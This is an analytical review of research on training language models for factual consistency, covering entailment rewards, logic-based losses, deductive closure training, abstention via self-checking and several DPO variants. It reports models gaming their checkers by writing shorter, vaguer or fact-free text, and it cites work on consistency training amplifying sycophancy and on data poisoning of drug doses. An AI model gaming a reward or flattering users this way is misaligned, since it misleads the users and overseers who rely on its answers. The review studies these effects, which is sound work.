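One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An article should therefore entail a faithful summary of it. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used this entailment as a reward in reinforcement learning.

They worked mainly with XSum, a set of 200,000 BBC news articles. The opening sentence of each article serves as the summary, and the rest is the text to summarize. As a result, many summaries include details missing from the rest of the article. Earlier research found that only 20% of the summaries follow from that text.

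Roit and colleagues first trained a model with 11 billion parameters in the ordinary way, to imitate these summaries, then continued with reinforcement learning. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the article entails the finished summary. Added up over a summary *y* of article *x*, the reward was

$$R(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailment}\mid x,y)+\alpha\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

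where *π* is the model in training and *π*<sub>0</sub> is the model before reinforcement learning. The first term is near zero when the classifier is confident of entailment and strongly negative when it isn't. The second discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, because a reward for entailment alone might produce summaries that are copied or nearly empty.

Human raters also judged 100 summaries from each model. They marked whether the article supported everything in a summary and whether the summary was salient, meaning that it conveyed relevant information:

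| Training | Article entails summary (classifier) | Fully supported (raters) | Salient (raters) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Ordinary, on filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, *α* = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, *α* = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The reward worked much better than deleting the training pairs that the same classifier rejected, which removed 40% of the data but hardly changed the raters' verdict. The raters' figures are the better guide to the size of the improvement, because the model was trained to raise the classifier's score. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries from the best model still contained something unsupported, usually a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. The classifier had accepted most of these summaries.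 Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on knowledge from its own training instead of the article.

Part of the gain came from including less information in the summaries. The best model's summaries were 18% shorter than before, and those of a model with only 220 million parameters ended up half as long as the reference summaries. Roit and colleagues also examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary changed during training with *α* = 0.2. In 27 of them, the new summary left out a detail, such as the crime for which police had arrested two people. In 13, it used vaguer wording, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" rather than that they had landed in Florida.

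Readers may not have lost much, since the raters found the shorter summaries more salient. The summaries also shortened less where the original ones were better. On Reddit posts, the entailment score rose from 94.1% to 99.4% and summaries became only 4% shorter.

An entailment reward doesn't test whether the article itself is right; checking claims against outside evidence requires a different reward. But agreement with a supplied source still matters in its own right. *EvidenceRL* (2026) points out that rewards for correct answers let a model reach them through reasoning that the evidence doesn't support.

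### Answers to other questions

Researchers often call the probability that a model gives to a statement its belief in that statement. They can measure it by asking, for example, "Is an albatross a bird?" and recording the probability of "yes". *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism.

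Earlier systems repaired such conflicts while the model was in use. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* describes one, BeliefBank, which stores the model's answers and uses a logic solver to flip those that clash with the others. Calanzone and colleagues instead put logical rules into the loss, so no solver has to run after training.

Take the rule that if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal. Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.6 to "an albatross is an animal". Only one combination breaks the rule, namely that the albatross is a bird but not an animal. The method treats the two beliefs as independent, so this combination has probability 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

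$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\big(1-p_{\text{bird}}(1-p_{\text{animal}})\big)=-\ln 0.64\approx 0.45$$

The model can lower this loss by raising the second belief, but also by giving up the first, which is true:

| Change | Bird | Animal | Chance of breaking the rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Raise "animal" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Lower "bird" | 0.225 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
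| Deny both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these starting values, training would mostly raise "animal". When each belief is written as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is closer to what training adjusts, the pressure on "animal" is *p*<sub>animal</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>bird</sub>) times the pressure on "bird", or 0.6/0.1 = 6 times. If the model had started with only 0.05 for "animal", the ratio would be 0.5, and training would mostly lower "bird". The loss puts more pressure on whichever belief the model is less certain of, which helps only if the more certain one is true.

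*Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that its stated rules match its behaviour, and deliberately lets either one change. If a model says it would refuse a request but then complies, training may lead it to refuse or to state a looser rule.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) acknowledged in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, a workshop version of their paper, that the loss can make a model less factual because it accepts combinations in which the first statement is false. They address this by adding known facts to the rule. If the training data states that an albatross is a bird, the loss accepts only the combination in which both statements are true. The loss becomes −ln(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.62, and lowering either belief now increases it.

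In the main experiment, Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on facts and rules from BeliefBank's dataset, then tested it on other facts from the same collection. Factuality is an F1 score, which combines how many of the statements the model calls true really are true with how many of the true statements it recognizes. A perfect score is 1. The other columns give the share of cases in which the model's answers obeyed each kind of rule:

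| Version of Llama 2 7B | Factuality | Negation | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Original, with examples in the prompt | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Implication rule with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All rules with known facts | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Training on the negation rule alone made the model more consistent about negation but slightly less factual. The large gains in factuality came when training also supplied known facts. The factuality score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because that model gave the same answer to a statement and its negation 99% of the time. If it correctly agreed that an albatross is an animal, it would almost always also agree that an albatross is not an animal. The model trained on all the rules is more useful,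 although it scores lower on factuality.

The method's main advantage is that it needs fewer facts. In a separate test, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw, a smaller question-answering model, on 5% of the available facts. Training with the logical loss gave a factuality score of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for ordinary fine-tuning. With 75% of the facts, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.95.

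The rules also have to be correct. Calanzone and colleagues illustrate their method with the rule that birds can fly, which would teach a model that penguins can fly. The experiments use yes-or-no questions, so they don't show whether a model writes fewer false statements in longer answers.

### Training on what the model's own claims imply

Writing logical rules by hand is slow, but a language model can produce related statements itself. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024), Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues used such statements to improve Llama 2 7B without any outside facts.

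The model writes a set of claims, called seeds. For each seed, it writes statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it, then estimates the probability that each statement is true. A program picks the most probable of all the consistent ways to label these statements true or false, and the researchers fine-tune the model on those labels.

This procedure can correct a seed. Suppose the model gives probability 0.6 to the false claim that albatrosses are mammals. It also gives 0.2 to the implied statement that they feed their young milk, and 0.9 to the contradicting statement that they have feathers. If the seed is true, albatrosses must produce milk and lack feathers, which has probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the seed is false, the most probable labelling is that they have feathers and don't produce milk, at 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The second labelling is 24 times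 as probable, so the model trains on the seed as false, despite initially giving it a probability of 0.6.

Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on CREAK, a set of claims that a model has to judge true or false:

| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model, examples in the prompt) | 71.7% |
| Seeds only | 80.0% |
| Seeds and related statements, no consistency check | 77.5% |
| Seeds and related statements, with consistency check | 83.5% |

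The full method cut wrong judgments from 28.3% to 16.5%. Unlike abstention, it increased the number of correct judgments, and it required no new facts. But training on the seeds alone achieved about 70% of the gain, and the difference between its 80.0% accuracy and the full method's 83.5% isn't statistically significant. The consistency check clearly helped when training included related statements. Without the check, adding those statements led to lower accuracy than training on the seeds alone.

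A second test used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. One pair, for example, said that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The model called both claims true in 19.2% of pairs, down from 34.4%, and judged both correctly in 49.6%, up from 36.8%.

Some of the apparent improvement in consistency came from the model calling more claims false. The published accuracy figures imply that the share of pairs in which it called both claims false rose from about 18% to about 28%. Those two answers don't contradict each other, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but one of them is wrong. When the researchers trained only on seeds and contradicting statements, the share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell further, to 12.0%, but it judged slightly fewer pairs correctly than with the full method.

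The method can also start from trusted facts, which makes it more like the rewriting methods that add coverage. After ordinary fine-tuning on statements naming a celebrity's parent, the model could name the celebrity when given the parent 2.2% of the time. Training on implied statements as well raised this to 48.3%, but accuracy at naming the parent when given the celebrity fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

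### Abstaining when answers disagree

A model that finds a contradiction in its answers can abstain instead of choosing between them. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriFY, a method that trains a model to check its answer and to abstain if the check fails.

In each training example, the model first answers a trivia question. A larger model then writes a second question that approaches the same fact differently, such as by rephrasing it or asking about a consequence. The original model answers the second question without its first answer in context, then answers the original question again with the second question and answer in context. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with an answer, and otherwise it ends with an abstention. After training, the model carries out the whole sequence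 by itself.

The examples contain false answers, which the model shouldn't learn to repeat. Altinisik and colleagues therefore leave those answers in the text but exclude them from the loss, a technique called masking. The model still trains on the checking questions and the judgments.

Altinisik and colleagues report 9.7–53.3% fewer hallucinations across models, with recall down by 0.4–5.7%. Recall here means how often a model answers, instead of abstaining, when it knows the answer. Their detailed counts for TriviaQA imply larger changes. With masking of the false answers only, wrong answers fell by 32–70% in the eight models, and right answers fell by 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points. The results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, are typical:

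| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Training to abstain on questions it got wrong | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Sampling several answers, abstaining if they differ | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |

Most of the reduction in errors comes from declining to answer, but the model also gained some right answers. It abstained on some questions that the original model had answered correctly, amounting to 4.8% of all questions, yet its accuracy fell by only 2.7 points. It must therefore have gained right answers on at least 2.1% of all questions. The second attempt may explain these gains.

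For Gemma 2 9B, VeriFY is only slightly better than sampling several answers, but its advantage is much larger for some small models. Qwen 2.5 3B, for example, gave 14.8% right answers with sampling and 50.0% with VeriFY. Kalai and colleagues test a simpler sampling check that compares two answers.

Training also seems to require examples of the model's own inconsistency. When Altinisik and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on examples generated by Qwen 2.5 7B, it abstained on only 1.5% of the questions. Gemma and Qwen have learned different things, so Qwen's contradictions don't indicate which of Gemma's answers are unreliable.

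### Consistent but false

A model can be consistent and still wrong. If it generates the statements that an albatross is a fish, has gills and lives underwater, none of them contradicts the others, so a loss that penalises only contradiction would not correct them. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to train a model on consistent falsehoods, for example to produce misinformation.

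*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) points out that logically incoherent answers are wrong whatever the facts are, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. But consistent answers can still be false. When Calanzone and colleagues fine-tuned Macaw on facts in the ordinary way, it learned to call almost every statement false, because about 90% of the training statements were. It scored 0.72 for consistency but 0.03 for factuality.

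The best argument for consistency training is that models tend to contradict themselves about facts they have learned poorly. Wei and colleagues found that the answers a model gives most often are also the most reliable. Akyürek and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified version of their method that has no consistency check. If the seed answers that lead to a given question are right with probability at least *p*\*, training improves the model's answer to that question when a correct seed multiplies the chance of answering correctly by more than 1/*p*\*. For seeds that are right 80% of the time, a correct seed would have to multiply the chance of a correct answer by more than 1.25.

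This defense fails for false statements that the model has learned well. If planted articles make up most of the training text about an obscure drug, the model may give the same wrong dose however the question is worded. Training for agreement across wordings without labels, as in *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), could not correct that answer.

VeriFY's training data has a related gap. Altinisik and colleagues kept examples in which a wrong first answer led to disagreement, but discarded those in which the model repeated its mistake. Discarding them avoids teaching the model to accept false answers, but it also gives the model no practice in detecting mistakes it makes consistently. After VeriFY training, 44% of the answers Gemma 2 9B gave on HotpotQA were still wrong, down from 56%.

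Training for consistency can also reinforce other faults. Pres and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) as evidence that such training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in models that researchers built to study such problems. They also warn that a model may avoid contradiction by becoming so cautious that it says little of use. They therefore recommend combining consistency with an ordinary training objective, or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point.

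Making a model more consistent often does little to make it more truthful. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained models to give explanations that match how they reach their decisions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, stayed about the same or rose slightly. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) offers ways to make answers about time and space agree with one another, but reports finding no effective way to make them agree with reality.

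The clearest reductions in factual errors came from methods that used an outside source of truth. Calanzone and colleagues supplied known facts, and Altinisik and colleagues used correct answers to decide which examples to keep. The main exception is deductive closure training, which raised accuracy on CREAK using only the model's own claims and probabilities. But most of that gain came from training on claims the model already rated as likely to be true, without comparing those claims with each other.

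## Training the model to prefer true statements to false ones

A developer who has a source of truth, such as Wikipedia, can check the model's answers against it instead of training the model to agree with itself. The developer samples several answers to one prompt, checks which have fewer errors, and trains the model to prefer those. Most such methods use preference pairs and a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

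### What the next-word loss and ordinary ratings miss

Suppose the training text says "Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 1/2. The loss on that word is 0.69 whether the other half of the probability is on "France" or "1955", which would also have been true, or on "Rome", which would have been false. Training lowers the model's score for every word that didn't appear, by an amount that depends on the word's probability, not on whether the word would have made the sentence false.

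The loss can even favor a less truthful model. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) imagine a model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" when asked where Ma was born. Ma was born in Paris, so the model is nearly always right, but its loss is very high if the training text words the answer differently. For example, if the model gives the text's wording a probability of 1 in 100,000, the loss is 11.5. A model that spreads its probability over many wordings and cities might give the same text a probability of 1 in 20, for a loss of only 3.0, even if most of the remaining probability were on cities where Ma wasn't born.

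Preference pairs can correct this because each pair includes an answer to avoid. But raters often favor answers that sound fluent and confident. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that raters may prefer a full sentence naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the bare reply "Canberra". The researchers trained seven open models on pairs built from Skywork, a public collection of preferences from people and from other models. They define the hallucination rate as the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scores below 5 out of 10 for factuality. Ordinary preference training raised this rate in five of the seven models, including Qwen2 7B, where it rose from 18.2% to 23.8%.

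### Direct preference optimisation

The loss comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a prompt *x* with a better answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and a worse answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here *π* is the model in training and *π*<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy from before training. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the better answer more probable, and the second is positive if training has done so for the worse answer. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that number, averaged over all pairs.

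At the start of training, the model and the copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln ½, or 0.69. The constant *β* sets how far the model has to move from the copy before the loss levels off. With *β* at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 once the odds of the better answer over the worse have grown by a factor of about 22,000. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if the better answer has 100 words, making each about 10% more probable would be enough to produce this increase.

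*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how the formula above follows from a common reinforcement learning objective, which is to maximise a reward *r* minus a penalty, weighted by *β*, for drifting away from the starting model. The model that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to *π*<sub>ref</sub> × *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup>. Solving for *r* gives *β* log(*π*/*π*<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. If raters prefer the better answer with probability *σ*(*r<sub>w</sub>* − *r<sub>l</sub>*), substituting these rewards gives the formula. Developers can therefore train on the pairs without building a separate reward model.

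Direct preference optimization (DPO) reduces false statements only if developers rank the answers in each pair by factuality. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. Training can therefore lower the loss by making both answers less probable, as long as the worse answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Ranking answers by their claims

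In 2023, paying people to rank answers by factuality was expensive. Professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and checking 505 biographies cost around $2,000. Tian and colleagues therefore automated the ranking in two ways.

The first method checks each answer's claims against Wikipedia with FActScore. The second uses no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of those answers that match the most common one. The wording matters because the vaguer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also draw the answer "basketball", which would make the model look unsure about the cello.

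Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies of each of 296 people, which gives up to 45 pairs per person, and marked the biography with the higher average score as the better one in each pair. They did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions. They then tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with claims counted per answer:

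| Version of Llama 2 7B | Biographies: correct | Biographies: wrong | Medical: correct | Medical: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the sampled answers | 12.19 | 5.19 | 11.75 | 6.75 |
| Meta's chat version | 19.03 | 6.41 | 9.63 | 5.50 |
| DPO, ranked by claim checking | 17.06 | 2.00 | 12.53 | 3.47 |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.31 | 2.06 | 11.41 | 4.80 |

Compared with fine-tuning alone, claim checking cut wrong claims by about half or more and increased correct ones. The confidence ranking also reduced wrong claims, but it slightly reduced correct ones too. It was less reliable on the older Llama 1, where wrong claims in medical answers rose from 6.31 to 6.88.

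Tian and colleagues started from Meta's chat version, which, like most chatbots, had already been trained on human preference ratings. Claim checking lowered its wrong claims from 6.41 to 4.06 in biographies but only from 5.50 to 5.25 in medical answers.

### Training on single sentences

The better answer in a pair may still contain errors. If nine of its sentences are true and one is false, DPO makes all ten more probable. It also makes the true sentences in the worse answer less probable. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave those sentences out of the loss:

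$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true in }y_w}\log\frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)}-\beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in }y_l}\log\frac{\pi(s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j)}\right)\right]$$

Here *π*(*s*) is the probability of a sentence given the prompt and everything before it.

Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each of 8,046 questions. A checking model called ANAH-v2 marked every sentence as true or false, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences became the pair. The figures below are average factual scores, from ANAH-v2 or from FActScore:

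| Training | New questions (ANAH-v2) | Same questions (FActScore) | Biographies (FActScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO on the ANAH-v2 pairs | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

ANAH-v2 produced the scores in the first column, which are the main result, but it had also chosen the training pairs. Measured by FActScore on the same questions, the gain is 6 points instead of 28, and the benefit of masking is 2 points instead of 9.

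One reason may be that ANAH-v2 counts a sentence without any facts as correct. After training, the number of sentences it counted as correct rose from 461 to 548, but the number of supported facts per answer, as measured by FActScore, stayed at about 5.9. The trained model may have been writing more sentences with little information. For example, when asked about the hei-tiki, a carved Māori pendant, it replied that the pendant's exact purpose is not well documented.

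Mask-DPO affected other abilities, lowering scores on one mathematics test (MATH) from 52.7 to 47.7 and raising scores on a test of graduate-level science questions (GPQA) from 26.8 to 31.8.

### New topics

Gu and colleagues' test questions concern topics that never appeared in training, so the model can't have learned the answers from the pairs. To find out what helps it generalise, they varied the number of topics and the number of questions about each:

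| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Score (ANAH-v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.0% |
| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.0% |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.6% |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.0% |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.5% |

With the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better than asking more questions about each topic, by 4 points in the smaller comparison and 1.5 in the larger. The score was still rising when all the data was used, so adding more topics or more questions per topic would probably have helped.

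Gu and colleagues suggest that a model confuses facts about topics it represents similarly, and that correcting one topic also corrects its neighbours. Their evidence comes from splitting the training topics into the half nearest the test topics and the half farthest away, with distance measured in the model's own internal representations. The model scored 73.4% after training on the near half and 68.9% after training on the far half, whereas two random halves differed by only 0.6 points. When they measured distance with another model's representations, the gap between the near and far halves was under a point.

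They also argue that training changed the model's knowledge and not just its choice of answers. When they sampled 256 answers per question and kept the best, the trained model scored 94.1% and the original 81.0%. If training had only made good answers more frequent, the original should have caught up given enough samples. But the trained model would also stay ahead if it had learned to write sentences with fewer facts, because ANAH-v2 accepts those sentences.

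Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, think that open-ended prompts such as "Tell me a bio" are poor training material, because the scores mix accuracy with length and checkers misjudge many claims. Their method, also known as PKUE, uses short questions with one answer, such as what year the first microwave quantum amplifier was built. They generated 177,714 of these questions from Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia, using only entries with at least half a million views. The model answers each question several times, a second model compares the replies with the reference answer, and DPO then trains the model on pairs of one right and one wrong reply.

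The method relies on facts the model can already produce some of the time. Baichuan 1, a Chinese model, got many more questions right with eight varied attempts than with one. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on questions from entries they had not used for training. They report that Qwen and Baichuan models improved on this test and on six others, which covered factuality, helpfulness and general skills, whereas earlier methods improved some scores and lowered others. They judged only about 86% of a sample of 1,000 training questions to be of high quality.

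### Correcting pairs that reward falsehood

Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, keeps ordinary preference data and repairs it. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as factual (0) or hallucinated (1). If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, F-DPO swaps them. It then subtracts a margin *λ* when the better answer is factual and the worse one is not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\right]$$

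Here *m* is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO formula, and *Δh* is the worse answer's label minus the better answer's. After the swaps, *Δh* is 1 for pairs that differ in factuality and 0 for the rest, which the method treats exactly as DPO does.

Take the question about Australia. The rater preferred "Sydney", which has label 1, to "Canberra", which has label 0. *Δh* is 0 − 1 = −1, so F-DPO swaps the answers, and *Δh* becomes 1. The researchers set *λ* to 100. Assuming that *β* is 0.1, the corrected pair has these losses as training separates the two answers. The pull is the strength with which the loss pushes them further apart, as a share of its maximum:

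| *m* | Loss, DPO | Pull, DPO | Loss, F-DPO | Pull, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.69 | 50% | 10.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 27% | 9.00 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.02 | 2% | 6.00 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.69 | 50% |

Under DPO, a pair has little further effect on the model once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Under F-DPO, a pair that differs in factuality keeps its full effect long after that, so these pairs come to outweigh pairs that differ only in style. Chaduvula and colleagues found similar results for *λ* between 50 and 100, probably because the effect at the start of training is already 99% of its maximum at *λ* = 50.

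The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000, only the better answer was factual. In 15,000 both answers were factual, and in 10,000 neither was. To get enough false answers, the researchers had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three errors. They tested the trained models on other prompts from the same source and on AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions. GPT-4o-mini scored all the answers:

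| Model | Original | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, original | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
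| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Qwen3 8B had the largest drop in hallucination rate, from 0.424 to 0.084. But its starting rate is oddly high, more than twice that of the older Qwen2 7B, and GPT-4o-mini also rated 49% of its original answers as not helpful enough. On AlpacaEval, only 4% of its original answers were not helpful enough, and 1.7% contained hallucinations. Something other than missing knowledge probably made the original answers to the first set of prompts so poor, and training may have fixed that as well. On AlpacaEval, F-DPO made this model slightly worse.

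The margin usually reduced hallucination more than the swaps did. In Qwen3 8B, swapping alone lowered DPO's hallucination rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%. When the researchers removed pairs in which both answers were false, two of the five models they retrained hallucinated less and three hallucinated more.

### What the pairs and judges reward

DPO trains a model to favor whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and truth may not be the easiest difference to learn. Gu and colleagues showed this unintentionally. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers, but not when it wrote the rejected ones. The preferred answers should have been more accurate, yet training on these pairs lowered the ANAH-v2 score from 49.2% to 39.4%. After training, the model wrote more than twice as many sentences,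 and 61% of them were false. As in FLAME's pilot study, the model had apparently learned to imitate detail without having the facts to support it.

F-DPO's synthetic errors carry a similar risk. A language model that rewrites answers to add errors may leave habits of phrasing that are easier to spot than the errors, and the model being trained could learn to avoid that phrasing instead. No published ablation tests this by removing the synthetic answers. The small, mixed changes on AlpacaEval are consistent with this concern, although most models had few errors there to remove. Results on TruthfulQA are evidence against it. Given a true answer and several common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 14B chose the true answer 50.0% of the time before F-DPO, 58.5% after it, and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. GPT-4o-mini does not score these choices.

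GPT-4o-mini scored the other F-DPO results and also labelled the training pairs. If it rates a false statement as true, the method trains the model to state it and the test counts it as correct. Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human ratings on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8, which is good but leaves room for the same errors in both the training labels and the test scores. GPT-4o-mini also seems to mix factuality with ethics. It gave 1 out of 10 for factuality to an answer that complied with a request to break an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that refused on legal and ethical grounds.

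Tian and colleagues had people check their results for Llama 1 7B against Wikipedia. For biographies, the raters found that the share of correct facts rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as FActScore measured. For medical answers, the raters measured a gain of 17.6 points and FActScore measured 27.2, so FActScore overstated the gain by about half. The confidence ranking is more exposed to shared errors because its judge is a language model with no reference text, and a false claim that this model repeats in all 20 samples gets a perfect score.

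Some of these methods also make answers shorter. In biographies, Mask-DPO reduced wrong claims from 31.6 to 15.2, but it also reduced correct claims from 16.8 to 12.2. Dropping claims at random until the biographies were equally short would have reduced wrong claims to 17.9, so brevity can account for about five sixths of the reduction in wrong claims. When Gu and colleagues ran Tian and colleagues' method on the same model, it left 24.0 wrong claims and 15.9 correct ones.

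Shorter answers can't explain the original result for Llama 2 7B, because its biographies became slightly longer under claim checking. They probably don't explain F-DPO's results either, since GPT-4o-mini rated all seven models' answers as more helpful than before on the first set of prompts.

### The same idea at earlier stages

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) apply DPO during continued pretraining. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If a model is trained on a thousand statements that brand A's shoes are red and one that brand B's are blue, it may learn that shoes are red whatever the brand. When a model was asked what the Peruvian town of Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among its 50 most probable replies.

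PretrainRL penalises these popular wrong answers. For each type of question, the researchers collect the 20 answers that the model gives most often, then pair the true answer with five wrong ones from that list. They add the next-word loss on the true answer, because DPO by itself tends to push down a false answer without raising a true one that starts with a very low probability. The share of PopQA questions answered correctly shows why both parts are needed:

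| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 13.1% |
| Next-word loss only | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| PretrainRL (both) | 37.7% | 48.6% |

About two thirds of the gain comes from ordinary training on the facts, and penalising wrong answers adds 8 to 10 points. Liu and colleagues appear to have tested the models on the same facts they trained on, since the training set has about as many questions as the benchmark and they describe no separate test set. The results therefore show better memorisation of supplied facts, whereas Tian, Gu and Zhang and their colleagues tested on new subjects. The 4B model kept most of its other abilities, although its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1.

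*PRISM* adds a penalty for poorly supported facts to supervised fine-tuning. It splits each training answer into atomic facts and gives every sentence a risk score between 0 and 1 for how poorly supported it is. A sentence that relies on an earlier, riskier one inherits the higher score. The usual loss still trains the model to imitate the answer, but words that state risky facts also incur an unlikelihood penalty. This penalty is the risk times a small constant times −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the word's probability.

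The penalty applies only if the word is the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was scaled down in proportion to the risk. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.7 and its nearest rival 0.1. At a risk of 0.6, the word would drop to 0.28 and the rival would rise to 0.24, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.7, the rival would overtake the word, so there is no penalty. This rule keeps training from promoting some other word that may be just as wrong, but it also exempts every word in a completely unsupported sentence.

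The measured gains are small. The average score on three factuality tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. On two of the tests, the models were given five retrieved passages, so the scores partly reflect how well they use documents. The 4B model's gain also depends on the strength of the penalty. Making the penalty ten times weaker or five times stronger left the average slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

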